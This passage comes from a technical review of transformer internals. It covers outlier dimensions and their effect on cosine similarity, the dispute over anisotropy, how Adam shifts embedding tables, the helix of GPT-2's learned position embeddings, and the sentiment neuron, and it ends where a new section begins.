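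*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) treats extreme values as a way to rescale the rest of the vector, as in the four-coordinate example, where one large entry made the others small. It reports that removing normalization removes the extreme values but makes models worse or less stable. The DynamicTanh experiments support this only weakly, since the 7B model's perplexity did not get worse and the 1B model of Owen and colleagues lost 0.4 percentage points of average accuracy.

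Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose a benefit of massive activations that does not depend on attention. They argue that these activations push a network's internal vectors away from the points where its nonlinear functions bend, so that small changes to the input have simpler effects. They found that massive activations grew during language model training at about the same time as the models became more resistant to small disturbances of the token embeddings. Many things improve at once during training, so this timing is weak evidence that one causes the other.

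## Outlier dimensions and unevenly spread vectors

Outlier dimensions have large values at nearly all tokens. They distort cosine similarity, the usual measure of how similar two vectors are, and contribute to anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to point in similar directions instead of spreading evenly around the origin. For several years many researchers assumed that all transformers are anisotropic, and the titles of two 2024 papers contradict each other on this point.

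### How one coordinate can dominate cosine similarity

Cosine similarity can be written as a sum over coordinates:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) calculated how much each coordinate contributes to the similarity.

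The vectors $u = (1, 2, -2)$ and $v = (2, 1, 2)$ have a dot product of $2 + 2 - 4 = 0$, so their cosine similarity is 0. If both are given a fourth coordinate of 9, their dot product becomes 81 and each has a squared length of 90. Their cosine similarity is then $81/90 = 0.9$, all of it from the fourth coordinate. With the same coordinate added, even the opposite vectors $u$ and $-u$ would have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

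If the fourth coordinate were 9 for every token, it would squeeze all similarities into a narrow range but mostly preserve their order. It does more harm if it varies. When the fourth coordinate of $v$ drops from 9 to 1, the similarity falls from 0.9 to 0.3, even though the other three coordinates stay the same.

The effect is stronger in trained models. Timkey and van Schijndel found that coordinate 667 averages 180 in the last layer of XLNet, a 2019 language model whose vectors have 768 coordinates. The others average −0.084, with a standard deviation of 0.77. Coordinate 667 adds about 32,400 to a vector's squared length, and the other 767 coordinates together add about 460. If two tokens both have the average value in coordinate 667, their similarity is about 0.99 when the rest of their vectors are unrelated and 0.97 when the rest are exactly opposite.

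Timkey and van Schijndel averaged the similarity between the tokens in 500,000 random pairs from Wikipedia. One coordinate contributed 88% of the average in layer 11 of BERT and more than 99% in layers 10 and 11 of XLNet. In the last layer of GPT-2, three coordinates contributed 97%. They found no dominant coordinate in Word2Vec or GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector.

They then removed the top coordinate and measured how much of the variation in the original similarities the remaining coordinates explained. The remaining coordinates explained 4.6% in layer 11 of BERT and 2.8% in the last layer of XLNet. In the last layer of GPT-2, they explained 82% after one coordinate was removed and 23% after three were removed. The dominant coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, so similarity scores in these layers may depend more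 on punctuation or position than on meaning.

This had already misled researchers about what the last layers do. Similarities between vectors from those layers hardly matched people's judgments of which words are alike, and several groups had concluded that the last layers lose general knowledge of language and specialize in the training task. Timkey and van Schijndel standardized the vectors by subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The last layers then matched human judgments about as well as the middle layers, or better, so the apparent loss of word meaning came from the similarity measure.

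### Disabling outlier dimensions

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, tested whether models need these coordinates. Each layer of BERT ends with a LayerNorm, which multiplies every coordinate by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias. The researchers looked for coordinates where both the scaling factor and the bias were at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. In the smaller BERT, which has 110 million parameters, they found coordinates 308 and 381. Setting the scaling factors and biases to zero at these two coordinates in all 12 layers changes only 48 parameters.

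The loss in predicting masked words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, equivalent to a rise in perplexity from about 10 to about 93. Disabling two random coordinates raised the loss only to 2.31. The table shows the results for all the models, with the number of coordinates disabled throughout each one.

| Model | Coordinates disabled | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2 | 2.26 | 2.93 |
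| BERT-medium | 2 | 2.00 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 2 | 2.30 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 2.28 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 1.93 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 1.99 | 7.85 |
| ELECTRA | 2 | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| XLNet | 2 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| BART (summarization) | 2 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2 large | 1 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

RoBERTa and ELECTRA are later relatives of BERT, and BART is a model that takes one text as input and generates another. Kovaleva and colleagues loosened their selection rule for RoBERTa and BERT-large because the strict version did not fit those models.

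They also disabled the two coordinates in copies of BERT that they had already trained further on specific tasks. The score for judging how similar two sentences are fell by 44.1 points, and accuracy at deciding whether one sentence follows from another fell by 27.9 points. The two coordinates mattered for different tasks. Disabling only coordinate 308 lowered the sentence similarity score by 23.4 points and the score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical by 2.2, while disabling only coordinate 381 lowered them by 4.4 and 22.2. BERT could still learn the tasks without these coordinates. When the researchers disabled both before the further training, the final scores were only 0.7 to 2.9 points lower.

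These results can be reconciled with those of Timkey and van Schijndel, who set single coordinates to zero in single layers near the output. In the last layer of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominate similarity hardly changed the predictions. Kovaleva and colleagues likewise found that disabling BERT's outliers in the last layer alone did no harm, but the loss rose as they disabled them in earlier layers too. A coordinate can therefore matter for the computation in the middle of a model and have little effect on the output in the last layer.

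GPT-2's robustness is more likely due to a milder test than to its being larger than the other models, as Kovaleva and colleagues suggest. The BERT results do not support the size explanation, since disabling the single most damaging coordinate raised the loss by 0.18 in BERT-small and by about 1 in both BERT-base and BERT-large. BERT normalizes after each addition, so zeroing the LayerNorm parameters erases the coordinate from the residual stream. GPT-2 has no LayerNorm at that place, so the researchers zeroed the weights with which the feed-forward layers write to the coordinate. This left in place whatever the embeddings and attention layers had written there. When the researchers disabled six coordinates in GPT-2, its perplexity rose more than 300-fold.

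All of these tests set the coordinates to zero, which removes both a constant offset and any information about the text. Replacing the massive activations in Llama 2 with their averages did no harm, so the losses in the table may also come more from removing a constant than from removing information.

The outlier coordinates differ from model to model. Kovaleva and colleagues found that two published copies of BERT-base, from different repositories, had outliers at different coordinates and with different signs. They also trained a BERT-medium, which developed one outlier, while the published BERT-medium had two.

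### Position embeddings as a cause

Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, traced outliers to the table of position embeddings. In their copy of BERT, coordinate 557 was the smallest entry in 96.6% of all vectors. Among the position embeddings, it was the smallest entry only in the one for the first position. They argued that LayerNorm spreads the value to all tokens because it applies the same scaling factors and biases to each. In RoBERTa, the two outlier coordinates, 77 and 588, were also extreme in the position table.

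They then trained a small classifier to predict a token's position from its vector, and the outlier coordinates contributed most to its answers. This shows that outliers carry information about position, but not that position embeddings cause them.

To test whether position embeddings cause outliers, Luo and colleagues trained two RoBERTa models from scratch on Wikipedia, one with position embeddings and one without. In the first, coordinate 81 was the largest entry in 82.56% of the vectors. The second had no outliers, but its perplexity was 354.0, compared with 4.3 for the first, because without position embeddings the model has no information about word order. Kovaleva and colleagues saw outliers appear in their own BERT-medium at about the time its loss began to fall. A model that learns very little might therefore lack outliers whatever the reason for its failure, so the retraining experiment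 is weak evidence that position embeddings in particular are responsible.

*An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2021) found no major outliers in multilingual BERT's average vector, although the model has position embeddings and much the same training procedure as English BERT. In the last layer of English BERT, a single coordinate contributed 38.5% of the average cosine similarity. In multilingual BERT, the largest contribution from a single coordinate in any of six languages was 4.1%. Rajaee and Pilehvar concluded that position embeddings cannot be responsible for the outliers.

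But Kovaleva and colleagues did find outliers in multilingual BERT, and disabling them raised its loss from 1.93 to 6.92. They looked for extreme LayerNorm parameters across the layers, while Rajaee and Pilehvar looked for extreme values in the last layer's vectors. The two can differ because a large scaling factor has little effect on a value close to zero. Multilingual BERT therefore has outlier dimensions in its parameters but not in its last-layer vectors.

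Even for those vectors, the counterexample shows only that position embeddings are not sufficient to produce outliers. XLNet is evidence that they are not necessary either, since it has a very strong outlier but no table of position embeddings, and instead encodes the distance between tokens inside the attention layers.

### Token frequency as a cause

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, propose that outliers come from the very uneven frequencies of tokens in text. In BERT, the size of a token's value at coordinates 308 and 381 correlated with the token's frequency in the training data much more strongly than at random coordinates. For coordinate 381, the correlation was highest in layers 4 to 6, where disabling the coordinate also did the most damage. For coordinate 308, the correlation was strong in the early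 layers, but disabling the coordinate hurt word prediction most in the late ones.

They also found that BERT without its outliers predicted common tokens too often and rare tokens too seldom. In an example from layer 10, removing the outliers eliminated the vertical stripes in the attention maps, which are attention sinks. All of this evidence comes from correlations or from ablations in a trained model, so it does not show why the outliers formed.

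To test the cause, Puccetti and colleagues trained three BERT-medium models from the same starting weights on differently prepared text. They then trained the models further to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and disabled the outliers one at a time. The table shows each model's accuracy in percent before and after they disabled the outlier whose removal reduced accuracy most.

| Training text | Full model | Worst outlier disabled |
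|---|---|---|
| separator after every sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 |
| separator only after every 256 tokens | 79.2 | 47.4 |
| separator after every sentence, many common tokens replaced by rare ones | 76.8 | 74.4 |

The last row is the main evidence for the frequency explanation because the model trained on more even frequencies depended much less on its outliers. But replacing common words with random rare ones also damages the text, and the full model was about three points worse. Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the effect. The middle row fits poorly with their claim that separators contribute because they are frequent. The text in that row had about a tenth as many separators, yet disabling the worst outlier did more than twice as much damage. They suggest that a model with a single damaging outlier relies on it more heavily.

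Evidence from other kinds of data is mixed. Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in a protein model or a speech model, which they attribute to vocabularies of only 30 to 40 entries. They found two in a vision transformer. Disabling both reduced its accuracy from 92.5% to 84.9% on a test with 100 kinds of image, but hardly changed it on a test with 10 kinds. A vision transformer has no vocabulary, so word frequencies cannot explain its outliers. Frequency may still contribute to outliers in language models, along with position, as Puccetti and colleagues suggest.

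### The Adam optimizer as a cause

Neither explanation accounts for why single coordinates stand out. Attention and feed-forward layers read the residual stream through learned matrices, so one could rotate all the vectors, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same outputs. These layers therefore do not favor any coordinate. Normalization usually does treat coordinates separately, because it learns a scaling factor for each one. Adam, the optimizer used to train nearly all language models, also does, because it divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradients.

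In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues (2023) concluded from training experiments that individual coordinates most likely stand out because Adam scales each parameter's update separately. If they are right, outlier dimensions come from a very common training recipe and not from the transformer architecture.

Adam also causes a related problem in the embedding table, as Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) show in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*. Take a model that uses the same matrix for input and output. Each row of the matrix receives the output gradient given in the section on glitch tokens, $(p_v - [v = y])\,h$. The probabilities add up to 1, so the gradients of all rows add up to zero:

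$$\sum_v \left(p_v - [v=y]\right)h = (1 - 1)\,h = 0.$$

With plain gradient descent, the average of all rows therefore stays fixed, although individual rows move. Adam breaks this balance because it divides a token's update by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that this average is roughly proportional to how often the token occurs, so rare tokens get relatively larger updates.

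Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the first is correct, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Leaving out the learning rate, plain gradient descent moves their rows by $+0.5$, $-0.3$ and $-0.2$ times $h$, which adds up to zero. If the second token is a quarter as common as the first and the third a hundredth as common, Adam divides their updates by 0.5 and 0.1, so the three updates become $+0.5$, $-0.6$ and $-2$, which add up to $-2.1$. The average row moves away from $h$, and over many steps the whole table shifts away from the origin, which makes the rows point in similar directions.

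Coupled Adam removes the imbalance by replacing the separate running averages for the embedding rows with one average over the whole vocabulary. To measure the effect, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk use a standard isotropy score for a table $W$ with rows $w_i$:

$$I(W) = \frac{\min_c Z(c)}{\max_c Z(c)}, \qquad Z(c) = \sum_i e^{\,c\cdot w_i},$$

where $c$ runs over the main directions of the table (the eigenvectors of $W^{T}W$). If the rows spread evenly, $Z(c)$ is about the same in every direction and the score is close to 1. If most rows lean one way, the score is close to 0.

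They trained pairs of GPT-2-style models that differed only in the optimizer for the embeddings, with three random seeds for each setting. The table shows the results after 20 billion training tokens, first for standard Adam and then for Coupled Adam.

| Model size | Isotropy score | Length of average row ÷ average row length | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.10 → 0.83 | 0.82 → 0.03 | 3.03 → 2.97 |
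| 355M | 0.25 → 0.95 | 0.82 → 0.02 | 2.79 → 2.75 |
| 760M | 0.28 → 0.94 | 0.73 → 0.01 | 2.68 → 2.65 |

Similarities between rows also correlated much more strongly with human judgments of word similarity (0.57 or 0.58, against at most 0.05). With only 5 billion training tokens, the largest model's loss was slightly worse under Coupled Adam (2.86 against 2.85).

This is much cleaner evidence than the retraining experiments on position and frequency, because the changed models worked as well as the originals or better. But it concerns the embedding table, and outlier dimensions may remain in later layers even when the table is more even. The derivation also assumes that input and output share one matrix and includes only the gradients from the output side.

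### The dispute over anisotropy

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words, which is close to 0 if the vectors are spread evenly. Ethayarajh found anisotropy in every layer after the input layer of BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older language model that is not a transformer. In the last layer of GPT-2, the vectors of randomly chosen words pointed in almost the same direction.

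The measurement covered three trained models, but the result came to be seen as more general. Other groups proposed reasons why training should produce anisotropy, mostly to do with rare tokens. According to *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024), researchers often assumed that any transformer would be anisotropic because nobody had found a counterexample.

Outlier dimensions had already made the measurement hard to interpret. Timkey and van Schijndel argued that the high average similarities came from a few coordinates and did not describe the space as a whole. Luo and colleagues found that BERT and RoBERTa vectors became close to evenly spread after they set the outlier coordinates to zero. But outlier coordinates do not explain anisotropy in every model either. Rajaee and Pilehvar found no dominant coordinate in multilingual BERT, yet they measured average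 similarities between 0.24 and 0.27 for six languages in it, compared with 0.34 for English BERT.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested whether rare tokens cause anisotropy. They measured the average similarity between vectors in every layer of four kinds of language model that build their input from characters or bytes, and so should not be affected by rare vocabulary entries. All of them were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, and the models that used only characters or bytes for both input and output seemed more anisotropic.

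Godey and colleagues found the same in speech models. Every layer of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper had an average similarity of at least 0.2. That is high, since two random vectors with 768 coordinates typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero. The exceptions among four vision transformers were MiT, which had evenly spread vectors, and ViT, which had a low average similarity in all layers. Most of the convolutional networks they tested, which process images without relying on self-attention, also had evenly spread vectors.

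They suggest that self-attention itself tends to produce anisotropy. They took a transformer block with random, untrained weights and added the same vector to all its inputs. As this shared vector grew, queries and keys became longer and attention concentrated on fewer tokens. They then followed a BERT model through training and found that the average query and the average key of a head began to point in the same or in opposite directions, while attention became more concentrated. On this account, a shared direction makes it easy for a head to produce very high or very low scores.

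The untrained block shows that a shared direction can sharpen attention, but it does not show that sharp attention requires one. Godey and colleagues state that they report correlations and do not demonstrate causes. They also found no significant correlation between the length of the average vector and anisotropy in some models, including HuBERT and one version of Whisper, so a single shared direction does not fully explain anisotropy.

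Machina and Mercer examined the Pythia models using text from their training data. They measured average similarity in every layer of five model sizes and applied the isotropy score to the embedding and output tables of all the models. For models with at least 410 million parameters, the output tables scored between 0.73 and 0.82, compared with a high of 0.52 in earlier work. In the last layer of the 6.9B model, the average similarity was 0.14. The 70M and 160M models were anisotropic at the output, although they share their training data and most of their design with the larger ones.

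The 1.4B and 6.9B models nevertheless had high average similarities in their middle layers, which fell sharply in the last transformer layer and the final LayerNorm. Godey and colleagues count a model as anisotropic if at least one layer is, so the 6.9B Pythia qualifies. Machina and Mercer call it isotropic because of its output. Both descriptions can be true if it is clear which layers they cover.

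The papers still disagree about whether anisotropy is "inherent" to transformers. Godey and colleagues' own evidence contradicts the strong reading, because MiT uses self-attention and has evenly spread vectors. Their results support a weaker claim, that most transformers are anisotropic in some layer, whatever kind of data they process. Machina and Mercer refute the common assumption that a transformer's output must be anisotropic, but using one model family. They also note that nobody had found a model with evenly spread vectors among those trained, like BERT, to fill in missing words.

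Machina and Mercer do not know why the large Pythia models differ. One possible cause is that Pythia has separate input and output embedding tables. But the small Pythia models also have separate tables and are anisotropic, and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose design and data are very similar, scored clearly worse than the large Pythia models. Machina and Mercer also found that the final LayerNorm of the large models has a small bias relative to its scaling factors. A large bias adds the same vector to every token, pushing them all in one direction. The small bias describes how the output stays even, but not why training produced that result, and they ask for an experiment that changes only the tables.

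Models trained with standard Adam had anisotropic embedding tables, while those trained with Coupled Adam did not. All of them used self-attention, so self-attention does not force the table to be anisotropic. However, Adam cannot explain the difference between small and large Pythia models, because the whole family shares one training recipe.

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) examines how anisotropy develops in the hidden layers by following several models through training, including EuroBERT, SmolLM2 and the Pythia family. From early snapshots, it extracts the main directions in which a model already moves its token vectors and compares them with the gradients later in training. Much more of the later gradient lay along these early directions than along the same number of directions at right angles to them, and the early directions also explained more of the anisotropy.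 The paper proposes that training keeps strengthening the same few directions. That could explain anisotropy in the middle layers without outlier dimensions, but the study only observed training runs and did not change a suspected cause and retrain. The paper still describes anisotropy as inherent to transformers, although Machina and Mercer had found evenly spread outputs in one of the families it studies.

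## Learned position embeddings in GPT-2

GPT-2's 1,024 learned position vectors form a helix when plotted in three dimensions. Experiments on GPT-2 small suggest that the model doesn't use this helix to find the previous token, although the shape looks well suited to that task. Several other models with learned position vectors lack this regular pattern.

### Learned and rotary encoding

GPT-2's residual stream starts as $x_i = e_i + p_i$, where $e_i$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$ and $p_i$ is that position's row in the position table. Each row has its own parameters, so nothing in the design makes row 500 resemble row 501. The table has no row for a 1,025th token.

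The original transformer used fixed vectors instead, made of pairs of coordinates that rotate at different speeds. For one pair with speed $\omega$, the vector for position $n$ is

$$p_n = (\cos \omega n,\ \sin \omega n).$$

Moving $k$ positions along the text always rotates this pair by the angle $\omega k$, so the same transformation shifts every position by $k$, as *CAPE* (2021) points out. The dot product of the vectors for positions $n$ and $m$ is $\cos \omega(n-m)$, which depends only on the distance between them. The survey *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) also describes this property.

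Rotary encoding applies such a rotation to each head's queries and keys and adds nothing to the residual stream. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) writes the resulting score between tokens $i$ and $j$ as $q_i^{T}R(i-j)\,k_j$, where the rotation $R$ depends only on the distance. If a query and a key are both $(1,0)$ before rotation and the angle grows by 10° per position, tokens 7 and 5 end up 20° apart and get a score of $\cos 20° \approx 0.94$, as do tokens 107 and 105. GPT-2 has to learn any such regularity from its training text.

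### The helix

Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. In GPT-2 small, three of the 768 directions account for about 90% of the variation among the position vectors, and the positions trace a helix along these three. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, credit this finding to Scherlis (2022) and Yedidia (2023). They also found the curve in the middle layers of GPT-2 Large after averaging the residual stream over 128 texts, which removes most differences that don't come from position.

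Of nine GPT-2 models compared, four from OpenAI and five that Stanford researchers trained on a public imitation of WebText, all but GPT-2 XL had a clear helix in their position embeddings. The helix therefore formed again when the Stanford models were trained on new data, but its exact shape changed. The Stanford helices had more loops and were less regular, and three directions captured less of their variation.

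The first and last positions do not fit the curve. The first position also acts as an attention sink, and in layers 4 to 11 its key is the only one that lines up with GPT-2's learned query bias, according to *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* found a helix even in a small transformer without feed-forward layers, with the last position near the centre of the plot. That may be because no later token can attend to the last position. If training also splits the text into chunks of 1,024 tokens, the last token's prediction has no next token to be compared with, so the last position's embedding would receive no gradient.

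Between these ends, the vectors have similar lengths. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, found only moderate variation after the first 100 positions in three sizes of GPT-2, and suggests that this limits a side effect of LayerNorm. Position vectors are nearly perpendicular to token embeddings, so the length of their sum is about

$$\lVert e_i + p_i\rVert \approx \sqrt{\lVert e_i\rVert^2 + \lVert p_i\rVert^2}.$$

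If a token embedding of length 3 is added to a perpendicular position vector of length 4, the sum has length 5, and normalizing it to length 1 shrinks the token's part to 0.6. With a perpendicular position vector of length 1.25, the sum would have length 3.25 and the token's part would be 0.92. The same word would then reach the first attention layer about one and a half times as strong at one position as at the other, a difference that position vectors of steady length avoid.

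### Finding the previous token by rotation

On a helix, the step from any position to the one before it is the same rotation plus a small shift along the axis. A head could build this step into its query matrix so that each query matches the key of the previous position. A straight line would also allow a fixed step, but 1,024 well-separated points on a line need very long vectors, and normalization removes most of the information in a vector's length. A helix keeps most of the information in the vector's direction.

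This scheme separates neighbouring positions poorly. Suppose the curve turns by 1° per position. The previous token would get a score proportional to $\cos 0° = 1$, while the current token and the token two places back would get $\cos 1° \approx 0.99985$. Softmax depends on the differences between scores, so the head would have to multiply the scores by about 4,500 to give the previous token twice the attention of either neighbour. At that scale, small disturbances from the token embeddings would often change which token gets the most attention.

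### Averaging the position vectors

One experiment tested whether GPT-2 small needs exact positions by replacing each row of its position table with the average of its group of 5 or 10 rows, so that neighbouring tokens usually received identical position vectors. If previous-token heads relied on the exact rows, they should have failed.

Averaging the position embeddings in groups hardly changed the output, and performance began to break down only at groups of about 50 to 100. With the averaged table, the model still copied strings in the right order. When prompted to repeat "apple orange", it gave "apple" a probability of more than 99% as the first word, and when the words were swapped it gave "orange" an equally high probability. The three main previous-token heads had nearly the same attention patterns as before.

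In the proposed explanation for this result, some early heads spread their attention roughly evenly over the tokens they can see. Because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the number of visible tokens grows by one at each position. In a simplified example, one coordinate of the position vectors runs from 0 to 9 over ten positions, and averaging in groups of five turns this into five 2s and five 7s. A head that averages everything up to the current token outputs $17/6 \approx 2.8$ at the sixth position, $24/7 \approx 3.4$ at the seventh and $31/8 \approx 3.9$ at the eighth. The head's output therefore differs across these three positions, even though they had the same value after the grouping.

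The early heads write this second position signal into the residual stream. To isolate it, the experimenter gave the model one token repeated 1,024 times and subtracted the average vector, leaving only differences due to position. The signal at layer 2 also forms a helix in nearly the same three dimensions as the original table, but follows a different curve.

Early previous-token heads use this signal without matching the previous position. Head 2 of layer 2 (counting from 0) gives higher scores to later positions along the curve. In the 1° example, neighbouring scores would then differ by $\sin 1° \approx 0.017$, more than 100 times the difference under matching. This rule alone would select the current token, because the model blocks all later ones. But the head also gives lower scores to tokens that resemble the current one, which leaves the previous token with the highest score.

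Head 11 of layer 4 then combines the results of several such heads. It attends almost exclusively to the previous token. The next most attended distance gets about 1% as much attention, compared with 33% as much in head 2 of layer 2.

Two interventions support this account. Averaging the second signal in groups of 10 just before layer 2 badly damaged the early head, but the same change just before layer 4 had little effect on head 11. Preventing every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 disrupted head 11, even though it left the position table intact. This is weaker evidence, because the intervention also stops the early layers from copying information about the previous word itself.

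*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) provides some independent support. It identifies five heads in layers 1 and 2 of GPT-2 that write the current token's position back into the residual stream. None of them is among the early previous-token heads in the averaging study. This is consistent with some heads writing the position signal and different heads reading it.

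GPT-2 small still needs approximate positions, and the second signal is partly built from the position table, so the averaging experiment does not show that the table is useless. But the helix is too coarse a guide to how the model finds the previous token, and a researcher who had studied only the table's shape would probably have settled on the wrong mechanism.

### Galactica, OPT and other learned tables

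*Giving LLMs too much RoPE* (Luo and Love, 2025) compares position tables by computing the cosine similarity between every pair of rows and averaging it by the number of positions between them. If the rows lie on a helix, the similarity falls and then rises again, since the curve returns to nearly the same direction with each turn. OPT and Galactica, two model families from Meta, also have learned position tables.

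| Model | Training text | Similarity between position vectors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, all sizes | web pages | smooth and periodic |
| Galactica 125M, 1.3B | academic papers | periodic |
| Galactica 6.7B | academic papers | closer to a simple decrease with distance |
| OPT 350M | general text | periodic, like GPT-2 |
| OPT 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6.7B | general text | no clear GPT-2 pattern |
| CodeParrot 110M, 1.5B | Python code | different from GPT-2 and from each other |
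| GPT-2 124M, retrained | neuroscience papers | weak decrease up to 450 tokens, then below zero and back |

Luo and Love leave the cause open. A learned position table is not enough to produce the pattern, since all of these models have one. Size does not explain it, because OPT 125M is about as large as GPT-2 small and lacks the pattern. The kind of training text does not explain it either, since OPT 350M differs from the other OPT models. The peaks fall at different distances in different models, so Luo and Love doubt that they reflect the structure of text. They suggest that the strong oscillations in GPT-2 and OPT 350M may be artefacts of training.

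In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-2 models on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers over five passes, with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a weight decay of 0.001. Some models read the text forwards, some backwards and some in a fixed scrambled order. The position vectors form a helix in Stanford's copies of GPT-2 but not in these models, so the architecture alone does not produce the pattern. The small learning rate may have left the vectors too close to their random starting values to form a helix. But the two sets of models also differ in their data, and separating these causes would require retraining models that differ in only one of them.

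GPT-2 XL's position embeddings have periodic similarities, but their three-dimensional plot looks much less like a helix than those of the smaller models. The helix and the periodic pattern are not quite the same finding, because periodic similarities can be spread over more than three dimensions. Four sizes of ALBERT, a relative of BERT, also have learned position vectors that vary within a few dimensions, along pairs of periodic components with different frequencies.

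### Position without a table

Models without a position table also develop position signals in the residual stream. For each layer and position, Song and Zhong (2024) averaged the vectors over thousands of texts and subtracted the overall average to get the position part (*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*). The table gives their results on web text, averaged over layers. The last column compares the size of the position part with that of the whole vectors after subtracting the overall average.

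| Model | Position encoding | Estimated number of dimensions | Relative size of position part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | learned table | 11.4 | 0.84 |
| BERT | learned table | 12.5 | 0.78 |
| BLOOM 560M | ALiBi | 10.2 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 7B | rotary | 9.4 | 0.14 |

ALiBi lowers attention scores in proportion to distance and adds no position vectors. All four models still had a smooth, low-dimensional position curve, often a spiral, though its relative size was much smaller in the two models without a table. In GPT-2, the curve persisted when the researchers used computer code instead of web text.

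The curve seems to depend on what a model learns. Song and Zhong trained a small transformer on addition problems, using the same kind of learned position table as GPT-2, and its position vectors changed abruptly from one position to the next. They report similar results with relative position encoding.

Other evidence from rotary models is less clear. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* estimates a position matrix from the middle layers of Pythia by feeding the model random tokens, and reports that the residual stream carries position there too. In Llama 7B, Ning and colleagues found a long tail of early positions leading into a dense cloud. They could not tell whether rotary encoding produced this shape or the vectors became more alike as the number of earlier tokens grew.

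Learned position embeddings can make a model depend on absolute position even when, as in most sizes of OPT, they lack GPT-2's periodic pattern. If a model used only relative distances, shifting every position by the same amount would not affect its predictions. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) found that GPT-2's top prediction survives moderate shifts, but less reliably than in rotary models. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (2022) measured perplexity on short sentences with shifted starting positions. GPT-2 and OPT almost always had the lowest perplexity without a shift, while RoBERTa and BART sometimes did better with one.

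Attention to nearby tokens is much more general. Luo, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-2, Pythia 70M and Llama 2 7B all favour nearby tokens, though the exact form of the preference varied. Trott's comparison of random seeds showed that previous-token heads also form in Pythia, which has no table of learned position embeddings.

The mechanism behind these heads may still differ. In the usual rotary setting, the fastest pair of coordinates turns by one radian (about 57°) per token. A head can use this pair to give the previous token a score proportional to 1 and that token's neighbours a score proportional to $\cos 57° \approx 0.54$, so it can pick out the previous token directly, without the chain of earlier heads that GPT-2 small seems to need.

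## Features that come from the dataset

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as the topic of a sentence or the presence of a bracket. Researchers often identify features by looking at the inputs that activate some part of the network most strongly. The data can mislead them in two ways. A feature may exist only because of the training data, so the same network trained on other data would lack it. The text that researchers feed to the trained network may also make one of its units seem to have a single meaning.

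### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model, a recurrent network, read text one byte at a time and updated a vector of 4,096 numbers after each byte. It was trained only to predict the next byte, with no labels marking reviews as positive or negative.

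The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to the 4,096 numbers and looked at how much each one contributed. One number, or unit, tracked sentiment. Its values on IMDB film reviews formed two separate peaks, one for positive and one for negative reviews. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 numbers. When the researchers held the unit at 1 while the model generated text, the model wrote mostly positive reviews, and at −1 it wrote mostly negative ones.

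Radford and colleagues attribute what the model learned to its training data. Sentiment is important in a review, so knowing it probably helps predict the text that follows. The model also did worse on text less like product reviews. It set records on short reviews of films and products. On Yelp reviews of businesses it scored 95.22%, slightly below a linear classifier based on common short phrases (95.64%). On a test of how closely two image captions are related, its answers correlated at 0.79 with the correct scores, compared with 0.86 for an earlier model trained on books.

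These comparisons are good evidence that the model's abilities depend on its training text, but they test the whole vector, not the sentiment unit. The researchers did not train the same network on other text to see whether the unit would disappear. The IMDB result shows that the unit works beyond Amazon, though only on reviews.

"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" leaves open why one unit carries nearly all the information about sentiment. It mentions the possibility that the recurrent network's gates, which multiply vectors entry by entry, favour individual coordinates. The claim that language models have a sentiment neuron may therefore differ in scope from the claim that they track sentiment, since tracking sentiment may depend mostly on the training text, while doing so in a single coordinate may depend on the architecture.

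### Copyright tags in horse photographs

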